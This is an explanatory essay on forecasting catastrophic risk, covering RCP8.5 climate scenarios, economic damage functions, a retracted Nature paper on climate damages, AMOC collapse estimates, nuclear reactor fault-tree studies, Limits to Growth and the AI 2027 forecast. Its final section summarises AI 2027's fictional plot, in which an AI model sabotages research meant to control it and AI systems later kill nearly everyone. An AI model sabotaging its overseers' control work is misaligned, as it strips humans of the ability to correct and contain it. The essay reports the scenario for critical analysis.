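RCP8.5 was partly the product of a tight deadline. After the IPCC's 2007 report, climate modellers needed new scenarios quickly, and energy modellers did not have time to work out full economic assumptions for them. Instead, they chose four levels of radiative forcing for 2100, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre, and found an emissions path leading to each. They planned to add the economic assumptions later, but these did not arrive until 2017, about five years late.

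Until then, RCP8.5 was the only one of the four paths without any climate policy, so researchers tended to use it to show what would happen without action. Its creators had placed it at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Their paper described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario", but hundreds of later papers called it "business as usual" without the "high-emission". Keywan Riahi, the paper's lead author, told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

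Senior scientists defended describing RCP8.5 as business as usual long after critics had objected. In 2021 Chris Field, who had co-chaired an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, the president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote that the description "remains 100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*). The same year, *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie 2021) compared climate research with breast cancer research that had relied on faulty material, and called the misuse of outdated scenarios "pervasive and consequential".

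The main problem with RCP8.5 was its assumption about coal use. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the scenario required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they considered "exceptionally unlikely". It even assumed that people would turn coal into liquid fuel for vehicles once oil ran short. Actual coal use levelled off in the 2010s, and solar power became cheap.

In their April 2026 paper, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends. In May Donald Trump posted that the UN's "top climate committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, pointed out that the IPCC neither produces nor owns the scenarios and had published no such admission.

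### Was RCP8.5 ever plausible?

Both sides of the more serious dispute agree that RCP8.5 was never the most likely future, but they disagree about why the world moved away from it. Chris Smith, one of the scientists behind the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised RCP8.5 for years, thinks the scenario was unrealistic from the start and that climate policy didn't make it implausible. In *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, he compares it to a projection of his son's height. His son grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16, and extrapolation would have made him nine feet tall at 28. The boy ate well and saw a doctor, but those weren't the reasons he stopped at six foot two. RCP8.5 relied on more coal than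 geologists had shown to be recoverable, and it assumed that solar costs would fall more slowly than they had for decades.

Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, accept part of this. They estimate that RCP8.5 and the new medium scenario differ by about 1.7 °C in 2100, and they attribute only about 0.7 °C of that to real progress. They get the smaller figure by comparing the medium scenario with the average of the older no-policy scenarios, about 3.5 °C, instead of the highest one. They also dispute that solar power would have become cheap by itself, since German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment paid for much of the expansion that lowered its price.

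Pielke would not accept the 0.7 °C either, because he believes that the older scenarios are all based on the same mistaken expectation of a return to coal, which would make their average too high as well. His claim seems too sweeping, because in some of the no-policy scenarios that Hausfather examined in 2019, coal use in 2100 was no higher than it was at the time. Projections from Climate Action Tracker, a group that assesses government policies, also give some outside support for a real decline. They fell from 3.6 °C under the policies of 2015 to 2.6 °C under those of 2026. But Hausfather and colleagues admit that nobody can measure the world that would have existed without those policies, so 0.7 °C is only a reasonable guess.

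Climate models calculated how much the world would warm if forcing reached 8.5 watts per square metre. That calculation doesn't depend on whether anybody burns enough coal to get there, so the retirement of RCP8.5 doesn't show that the models were wrong. Gavin Schmidt (2026), who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, considers the change of scenarios routine. He adds in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that modellers still need extreme paths. For instance, the IPCC's averages for a world 4 °C warmer needed enough models to get that hot, and in practice they did so only under SSP5-8.5.

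It does show that the experts who write scenarios can share a mistake for a long time. The top scenarios for three successive IPCC reports all led to between 4.6 and 4.9 °C of warming in 2100, although teams of modellers revised them each time. The new top scenario leads to 3.3 °C. Pielke (2026) found in *The Retreat Continues* that its total fossil fuel emissions fell by about a fifth between the preliminary version in April and the final one in July. Schmidt admits that banks and consultants have treated scenarios as predictions, and he thinks around a decade is far too long between updates.

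The world could still become very hot without the emissions in RCP8.5. The high scenario's range for warming by 2100 extends to 4.4 °C, and the medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150. Those outcomes require a sensitive climate or a carbon cycle that releases more greenhouse gas as the planet warms, whereas RCP8.5 reached them through heavy coal use.

### From temperature to lost income

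Economists estimate the cost of warming with a damage function, a formula that converts a rise in temperature into a loss of output. The best-known one comes from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy that Nordhaus built. One version of it is:

share of output lost = 1 − 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)²)

T is the warming in degrees Celsius. The economist Martin Weitzman thought the formula greatly understated the damage from extreme warming, and in 2012 he proposed adding a second term, (T / 6.081)^6.754, inside the brackets with the first. He chose these numbers so that the world would lose half its output at 6 °C of warming.

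| Warming | Loss with Nordhaus's formula | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |

The formulas give nearly identical results at 2 °C, so even perfect measurements of today's economy would hardly help us choose between them. At 6 °C, one predicts a loss that a few years of growth would make up, while the other predicts a ruined civilisation. No modern economy has experienced anything like 6 °C of global warming, so we have no data for that part of the curve.

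Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called the models that contain such formulas "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" in *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013). He wrote that their account of climate damage has "no theoretical or empirical foundation" and that their precise results create a false impression of knowledge. He is less critical of estimates of climate sensitivity, because those are at least based on physics. In a later book, which the Independent Institute reviewed, he described Nordhaus's formula and an earlier one of Weitzman's as "just arbitrary functions".

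Pindyck is right about high temperatures, where economists chose the shape of the curve. His criticism is less convincing at lower temperatures than it was in 2013, because economists have since gathered much more data on how economic growth varies with the weather. The most prominent attempt to use these data shows how hard it is to get a reliable estimate from them.

### The retracted *Nature* paper

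In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published "The economic commitment of climate change" in *Nature*. They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in regions within countries, about 20 per country on average, and allowed one year's weather to affect growth for up to ten years afterwards. They concluded that within 26 years the world's income would be 19% lower than it would be without climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049. They projected a loss of 62% by 2100, about three times as much as in similar earlier studies.

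The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, soon based its updated estimates of climate damage on the paper, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

Three other researchers, Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, then tested the result by removing one country at a time. The Daily Herald reported that removing Uzbekistan changed the projection dramatically, while removing any other country barely changed it. The data showed Uzbekistan's economy collapsing by 90% in 2000 and rebounding by 90% a decade later (The Daily Climate, *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*), but neither had happened. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss for 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss for 2100 fell from 62% to 23%.

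PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the fault to a currency conversion. Whoever compiled the data for 1995 to 1999 used market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The later figures came from a different source, which created a huge artificial jump between 1999 and 2000.

In a second critique, Schötz (2025) pointed out in *Matters Arising* that dividing a country into 20 regions doesn't provide 20 times as much information if the regions rise and fall together. He found a correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country after removing everything the statistical model could explain. The average of 20 measurements this closely correlated is only about as reliable as the average of one and a half independent ones. The original analysis treated the regions as independent, so its range was too narrow. In that analysis,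 damage under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, this did not happen before 2100.

The researchers corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that combined two data sources, added a control for economic trends unrelated to climate and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only slightly, from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper in December 2025.

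They said in a statement, which PIK (2025) sent to the website Retraction Watch, that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". But they maintain that their main conclusions are still consistent with other research: climate change does serious economic damage, the damage costs more than ambitious emissions cuts would, and the worst of it falls on poor countries that did least to cause climate change. They plan to submit a revised version for peer review.

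Schötz, who also works at PIK, told Retraction Watch (2025) that the correction had not resolved his objection. The authors say that the correlations fade with distance, but Schötz replies that regions are correlated because they share an economy, however far apart they are. His published figures support this: in the original model, regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had a correlation of 0.66, about the same as for closer ones, while the correlation between nearby regions in different countries was only 0.17. The authors have also calculated wider ranges that group regions by country, but they kept the 500-kilometre limit for their main result.

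The EDHEC Climate Institute defended the field by reporting that its own estimates, from different data, had the same sign and order of magnitude as those of Kotz and his colleagues. That is evidence that the damage is real, but it doesn't help much in determining how large the damage is, because 6% and 17% could both pass that test, and a government might plan quite differently for each. Besides data errors, the projection method can also distort the estimates. Economists usually raise every day's temperature by the same annual average. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, found in November 2026 that allowing for differences between seasons increased the estimated loss of annual growth by about 16%.

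Cowen was therefore right to call the claim about rising costs the weaker one. But he wants AI forecasters to submit their work to peer review, and peer review missed the Uzbek error. Other researchers were able to find it sixteen months after publication largely because the data and code were public.

### Weitzman's argument about extremes

Weitzman is better known for an argument he published in 2009 and called the dismal theorem. To calculate the expected cost of climate change, an economist multiplies the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Weitzman showed that extreme outcomes can make up a large part of this total, although they are usually too unlikely to add much.

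Suppose that above some temperature, each further degree is half as likely as the one before but does three times as much damage. Each degree then adds 1.5 times as much to the expected damage as the previous one, and the total grows without limit. If the damage multiplies by only 1.5 per degree, each degree adds three quarters as much as the last, and the total approaches a finite limit. Whether the total is finite therefore depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink compared with how quickly the damage grows, and evidence about both is scarcest at the highest temperatures.

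Weitzman thought the expected loss from climate change could be unbounded. Scientists estimate climate sensitivity from limited evidence, so the probability of very high values shrinks slowly, and losses grow almost without limit as people's consumption nears zero. Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's theorem holds only under special conditions, including extreme aversion to risk. In practice, economists have to cap the possible loss, and the result depends heavily on the cap they choose.

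Pindyck and Weitzman use different methods, but both think that the possibility of catastrophe is the main reason to cut emissions, and that we can learn very little about it from standard models. In a paper on climate uncertainty, Pindyck compares early action to buying insurance. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, which is another reason to act soon. But money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover if the danger turns out to be small, and he finds it unclear which of these two kinds of irreversibility matters more.

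### Abrupt change in the Atlantic

Economists usually leave tipping points out of damage estimates. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate moves into a different state and doesn't readily return. One of the most closely studied candidates is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north. There the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the circulation collapsed, north-western Europe would become much colder and the tropical rains would shift.

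Meltwater and extra rain can weaken the Atlantic circulation by making the northern Atlantic less salty, so that its water sinks less easily. A weaker current then brings less salt from the south, which makes the north fresher still. The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961, with a model of two boxes of water, that this feedback can give the circulation two stable states, and that a small push can move it from one to the other. The mechanism is simple physics, but it is hard to find out how close the real ocean is to the threshold for such a shift.

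Some researchers look for the answer in past measurements. A system close to a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, as a ball rolls back more slowly in a shallow bowl than in a deep one. The system's fluctuations therefore become larger and last longer. Instruments have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute. In 2023 they estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095.

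That range is narrow only because the method assumes that the temperatures of one patch of ocean track the whole circulation, that the system is heading for a particular kind of threshold, and that it is approaching that threshold at a steady pace. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated this sort of calculation in 2024 with different temperature records and ways of filling gaps in them. Their estimates of the collapse date ran from 2050 to 8065.

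Full climate models have generally given more reassuring results. In 2021 the IPCC expected the AMOC to weaken this century but had medium confidence that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Jonathan Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the circulation survived in all 34 models they examined, even under extreme greenhouse gas levels or a large influx of fresh water. In these simulations, winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface, which sustained a weakened circulation.

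However, the models may be too stable. René van Westen and colleagues showed in 2024 that a full climate model can tip, although they had to add far more fresh water than Greenland now supplies. Standard climate models do not yet fully include ice sheets, and separate ice-sheet models have their own faults. Schmidt notes that in one large comparison, none of the Greenland models simulated melting as fast as the real ice sheet's, even under RCP8.5.

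Whether a simulation shows a shutdown also depends on how far into the future it runs. In 2025, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that ran well beyond 2100. In all nine with very high emissions, the deep northern overturning eventually shut down, after winter mixing had begun to fail, often decades earlier. Those nine used the emissions path that ScenarioMIP has now retired, but some simulations with lower emissions ended the same way. Drijfhout's group and Baker's disagree partly over definitions, because a weak current kept going by the wind can count as a surviving circulation or as the remains of a collapsed one. The ScenarioMIP team now asks modelling centres to run all the new scenarios to at least 2150 and a few to 2500, which should make such late changes easier to detect.

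The early-warning statistics and the models disagree because they have different weaknesses. The statistics are based on observations of the real ocean, but the record is short and indirect. The models contain the relevant physics, but their thresholds can't be checked against a real event because nobody has observed the modern circulation collapse. Combining different kinds of evidence narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, but it has not yet produced an agreed probability of AMOC collapse.

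### Storylines

Some climate scientists have responded by describing severe events without estimating their probability. They call such a description a storyline. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues, who set out the approach in 2018, define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how an event unfolded or could unfold. Scientists use storylines to examine what would follow if an event happened.

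Scientists at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute simulated the European heatwave of July 2019 by making a climate model follow the winds that had occurred, then repeated the simulation with the same winds in a warmer world. The difference shows how much hotter that heatwave would be in the warmer world. This method relies on the most secure part of the science, the effect of extra heat and moisture, and doesn't require predicting how often such winds will occur, which models do poorly. A hospital or an electricity company can use the result to check whether it would cope.

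In 2021, the IPCC used a storyline for sea level because it could not assign a reliable probability to a rapid breakup of the Antarctic ice sheet. The storyline described how a breakup might happen and what its effects would be. The IPCC said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, and it gave this statement low confidence.

A storyline has to obey the laws of physics, which excludes a lot of bad speculation. But physical consistency is only weak evidence that a story is likely, and an author who wants to alarm people can choose the most frightening consistent one. Storylines are useful for deciding what to prepare for, but much less so for deciding how much to spend on it, because that depends on how likely the event is, and a storyline doesn't include a probability.

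Climate science thus forecasts catastrophe much less reliably than it forecasts average temperature. The IPCC can give a likely range of warming for a given emissions path, but it has no comparable range for the chance that warming ruins the world economy or shuts down the Atlantic circulation. Climate scientists have far better measurements than AI forecasters, yet they have mostly declined to give the kind of catastrophe probability that critics ask AI forecasters to provide.

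## How have the risks of other technologies been modelled?

Nuclear engineers have published the kind of catastrophe probability that climate scientists have mostly avoided. By the mid-1970s, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting their fuel, so nobody could calculate a rate from past accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, instead estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the study, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million.

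A few years earlier Jay Forrester, also at MIT, had built a computer model of the world in which population and industry grew and then declined in the twenty-first century. Both teams wrote down their assumptions for anyone to inspect, which is what Cowen asks of AI forecasters. They differed greatly in how much evidence they had for those assumptions.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree follows an initial failure through branching steps, each with a probability. Rasmussen's team illustrated the method with a large break in a cooling pipe. The outcome depends on whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether sprays and filters remove radioactivity from the air, and whether the containment building holds. These four yes-or-no questions give 16 paths. But none of the other systems can work without power, so the eight paths that begin with a power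 failure reduce to one, which leaves nine.

Most of these systems had never failed as a whole, so engineers had no failure rate to look up and estimated one with a fault tree. They start with the failure of a system, ask which smaller failures could cause it, and continue down to parts such as pumps and valves, for which there are records. For example, the safety systems need alternating current to drive them and direct current to run their controls. If each supply has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or the plant's diesel generators, so engineers multiply the probabilities of losing each to get the probability of losing both. If the chance of losing the grid is 0.02 and the chance of losing the diesels is 0.05, the chance of losing alternating current is 0.001.

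The two kinds of tree combine like this. All the numbers are only illustrative.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A large pipe breaks | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Power then fails, and the core melts | 0.002 |
| Power works but emergency cooling fails, and the core melts | 0.998 × 0.01, or about 0.010 |
| The core melts by either path, given the break | about 0.012 |
| A pipe breaks and the core melts | about 1.2 in a million per year |

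Rasmussen's team added up the probabilities of many such sequences to reach one in 20,000. A few hundred reactor-years had produced too few failures to give reliable rates for most parts, so the team also used records from coal and oil power stations, chemical plants and other industries. Even so, the plausible range for a failure rate typically spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and in a few cases 1,000. A computer repeatedly drew failure rates at random from these ranges to measure how much the accident probabilities varied. The team concluded that its probabilities were right to within a factor of five either way.

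Such poor data can produce a fairly narrow range because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose an engineer multiplies three failure rates, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is probably within a factor of about seven of the true value. If all three rates share the same mistake, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27.

### When safeguards fail together

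The failures also have to be independent, or multiplying their probabilities gives too low an answer. In a common-cause failure, a single event defeats several safeguards at once. In the example above, suppose that one grid failure in ten comes from a disaster that also destroys the diesel generators. The chance of losing alternating current then rises from 0.001 to about 0.003, even though the grid fails no more often and the diesels' ordinary faults are no more common.

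Rasmussen's team knew this and spent much of its effort looking for such links. In 1977 the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the results. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) found that the team's treatment of common causes was still inadequate.

Their most striking example concerned control rods, which slide into a reactor to stop the chain reaction. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. According to records, a single rod fails with probability one in 10,000. If rods fail independently, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If 1% of single-rod failures have a cause that also makes the other two fail, it is about one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures and got one in a billion. Lewis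 and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would be about one in two million, 500 times higher than the team's figure.

They preferred an estimate based on a real failure. During a test, operators in Germany had found that a reactor's whole emergency shutdown system did not work. The commission's staff counted one such failure in 659 reactor-years and allowed for the time a fault might go unnoticed between monthly tests. This gave a failure probability four to five times the one in the *Reactor Safety Study*.

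A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already shown that a single cause could disable several safety systems at once. In March 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to insulation, and the flames spread to cables serving systems that were meant to back each other up. The builders had broken the rules for keeping those cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators lost the last four of eleven pressure relief valves. Their only remaining source of water was a pump that was intended for something else and too small for the job, but they repaired the valves in time.

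Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had a one in 300 chance of melting the core. The team treated the last four valves as if they had failed at random, which implied a 63% chance that they would fail sooner than they did. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air and had used up their supply. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one. The formula was a reasonable default for parts whose failures nobody understood, but here the cause was known, so the team could have calculated when the air would run out.

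### What the reviewers concluded

Lewis and colleagues considered event trees and fault trees sound methods and wanted the commission to use them more. They could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty range, a factor of five, was too narrow. They declined to offer a replacement. The team that produced the estimate had analysed only two reactors in detail and applied the results to about 100, without allowing for the uncertainty this added. It had also underestimated operators' ability to improvise, as they did at Browns Ferry, which would make the estimate too high.

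The reviewers also held that nobody can prove that a tree includes every path to an accident, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. Some thought that missing paths could raise the risk by only a small factor, because several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed few surprises. Another reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

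The nuclear industry's research institute disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argued that the estimated risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it agreed with the reviewers that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13 in its own estimate.

Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement in principle, noting that racetrack odds are matters of opinion but still match the results well over many races. Rasmussen's experts estimated the chances of individual steps that resembled things they had seen, rather than simply guessing the overall chance of a core melt. Hubinger's 10% for extinction by AI is the kind of overall guess that Rasmussen's team avoided.

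The executive summary, the most widely read part of the study, said that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people in an accident as a meteorite was. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes the commission as adding that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for the overall risk.

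### Three Mile Island and later accidents

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The pumps that supplied water to its steam generators stopped, and workers had left valves on the backup supply closed after maintenance. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as intended, but then it stuck open. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the signal to close had been sent. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The instruments seemed to show too much water in the system, so the operators turned down the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

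At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started correctly, but operators who misunderstood the situation overrode it. A fault tree can easily include a valve that somebody forgot to open, but it is much harder to include a sensible action based on a wrong idea of what is happening, because an operator could have so many wrong ideas. Lewis and colleagues had warned that operators might make an accident much worse or much better in ways that are hard to analyse, but they thought the study had probably underrated how much operators would help. The accident was evidence against that view, which Browns Ferry had supported.

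The accident at Three Mile Island improved the reputation of Rasmussen's study. In its own history of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes that the work was "rescued by a major reactor accident". Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, human errors and unplanned shutdowns contributed a great deal to the risk, at a time when regulators worried mainly about the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission was neglecting this finding. The accident involved a small leak, human errors and an unplanned shutdown.

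Half a century of operation now provides a rough test of the overall figure. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years, so at the study's rate we would expect about one core melt. There have been three major accidents of this kind: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one in about 7,000 reactor-years. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one in about 4,000, which is at the pessimistic end of the team's range.

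The study was therefore probably too optimistic, but the test is weak. Three accidents are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. The Chernobyl reactor was also a Soviet design very different from the reactors Rasmussen's team analysed, and engineers changed plants and training after each accident. The record still makes the industry's claim hard to believe, because even one core melt by now would have been unlikely if the study's rate had been 12 times too high.

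Fukushima was a common-cause failure on a larger scale. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the diesel generators and much of the electrical equipment. This is the branch in Rasmussen's example where the power fails and nothing else works. Analysing one reactor at a time would also not have shown that a single tsunami could disable three reactors. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had listed earthquakes, floods and tsunamis among the likely common causes, and advised protecting plants against these events directly instead of relying on backups.

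### Forrester's model of the world

Forrester published his model in *World Dynamics* in 1971. It tracked population, capital, natural resources, pollution and the share of capital devoted to farming, and calculated how each affected the others. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues then built a larger version for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which sold millions of copies.

In the main run of the larger model, industry grows because factories produce the machinery for more factories. This growth uses up resources, so an increasing share of capital goes into extracting what is left. Eventually too little capital remains to replace worn-out machinery, and industrial output falls. Farming depends on industry for fertiliser and equipment, so food production falls too, and population declines after a delay. When the modellers doubled the initial resources, industry grew for longer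 and pollution caused the collapse instead.

The book's figures for chromium show why extra resources make so little difference. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use at the time. With use growing by 2.6% a year, they would have lasted 95 years, and five times the reserves only 154. The arithmetic is correct, but if engineers also reduced the chromium needed for each unit of output by 2.6% a year, total use would stay constant and the original reserves would last 420 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast people learn to use less, which can't be predicted from the size of the reserves.

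### "Measurement without data"

William Nordhaus, who published his formula for climate damage twenty years later, attacked Forrester's book in a 1973 article titled "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data". He counted 43 variables and 22 nonlinear relationships, and complained that Forrester had not taken any of them from data or empirical studies. The model contained no continuing technical progress, no discovery of new resources and no prices to make people switch to substitutes when something became scarce. Nordhaus also argued that population in the model grew faster as people became richer, whereas birth rates in real countries had fallen as incomes rose. When he changed some of these assumptions, the model no longer produced a collapse.

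Forrester and his colleagues Gilbert Low and Nathaniel Mass replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had misread the population equations. He had varied income while holding food, crowding and pollution fixed, then compared the result with countries where all four had changed together. They argued that the complete model was consistent with his data. This was a reasonable answer on population, but it did not resolve the larger complaint, because many different equations can be consistent with the same data.

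Forrester had a better defence in a 1961 book, where he argued that a modeller who leaves out an influence because nobody has measured it is assuming that its effect is zero, which is probably the one value known to be wrong. That is a good reason to include a guess, but it also applies to technical progress, which Forrester had left out. Robert Boyd added it to Forrester's model in a 1972 article in *Science*, using assumptions that a technological optimist might make, and the model no longer produced a collapse. Boyd's numbers were guesses too, so the same equations could support either side, and nobody had the measurements to determine which was right.

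The modellers also said they were describing tendencies, such as growth followed by collapse, and not predicting dates. That makes the models harder to test, but some comparisons are possible. In Forrester's main run, world population peaked around 2020 at less than 6 billion. The actual population that year was about 7.8 billion and still rising.

*The Limits to Growth* has done better. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared it with thirty years of data in 2008 and found that the main run fitted well. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with newer data. The closest matches were now the run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technical progress, which ends in a much milder decline. Herrington noted that these runs had not yet diverged much. Both comparisons cover decades in which nearly everything in the model grew, so a model with no limits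 could have matched much of the data, and the collapse that made the book famous remains untested.

### Measured parts and a bounded system

Rasmussen's failure rates were rough, but they came from actual failures of pumps and valves, and better records could improve each rate separately. Forrester had no comparable way to test how worldwide crowding affects the death rate, because there is only one world and everything in it changes at once. Pindyck later made a similar criticism of Nordhaus's own damage formula.

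The physics of reactors also limited what Rasmussen's team had to consider. A large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt, and the fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the cooling removes it. This happens when coolant is lost or when the reactor's power and cooling get out of balance. The team could still miss a path to one of those conditions, and it underrated fires, but it could rule out scenarios that led to neither condition. Nothing similar limited what could happen to the world economy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that frontier AI lacks such limits too, because the systems are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments.

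Even with these advantages, fault trees were better at finding weak points than at estimating total risk. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, engineers in the 1960s had mostly used them to compare designs, because limited data and unforeseen mishaps made the overall probabilities unreliable. Rasmussen's team found that a problem with check valves was the largest single contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two reactors it studied. Plants with the same arrangement had dealt with the problem by 1978, which they could do without knowing whether the total risk was one in 20,000 or one in 4,000. Lewis and colleagues advised analysts with poor data to map the possible accidents and state the limits of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify" what they could not.

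## What do scenario forecasts such as AI 2027 calculate, and what do they assume?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI, published with numerical forecasts of when AI systems will gain certain abilities. The story goes on to describe the deaths of nearly everyone, but no calculation covers that part.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote AI 2027 with Eli Lifland and other colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads. Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts. In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By early 2026 it improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. Chinese spies steal its best model in February 2027. By the end of that year AI surpasses people at every cognitive task, and staff find signs that their model is sabotaging the research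 meant to control it. A committee of executives and officials then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company doesn't slow down, AI systems build a robot economy, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows down for a few months and changes its methods, and the new methods happen to work.

Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff (how quickly AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence), the goals AI systems might have, and security. They are less closely tied to the story than Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he wrote that they turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". Eli Lifland, who worked on the timeline and takeoff forecasts, said in AXRP's *50*, an episode of an AI safety research podcast, that the computing power forecast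 came early and went straight into the story. The timeline and takeoff forecasts came later, he said, when moving the plot by a year would have meant rewriting much of it. They influenced the spacing of some events, but mainly explained what the team already thought. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024, and it had slipped to 2028 by publication.

AI 2027 also states where its evidence gets weaker. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, AI speeds up AI research from 2027, and AI 2027 says the progress it describes for that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

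### Infinitely many doublings

The original timeline model estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmer much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's measurements of AI time horizons. A model's time horizon is normally the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. The forecasters required 80% success instead. By that standard, the time horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and they expected it to double in about four and a half months.

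The date then depends on whether later doublings take as long as the first. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to a steady pace, 45% to an accelerating one and 10% to a slowing one. In the accelerating case each doubling took 10% less time than the last, so the second took 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

time = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 4.5 / 0.1, or 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling.

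| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, if each takes 10% less time | Months, if each takes 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 | 23 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about six working weeks | 29 | 45 |
| 20 | About 130 working years | 40 | 90 |
| 30 | About 130,000 working years | 43 | 135 |
| Infinitely many | No limit | 45 | Never |

On the accelerating curve, the forecast date depends little on how good a superhuman coder has to be. Lifland thought it would need a time horizon of ten years, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. That disagreement separates their dates by about 28 months at a steady pace, but by only eight on the accelerating curve. The model then brought both dates forward because it assumed that better AI would speed up research.

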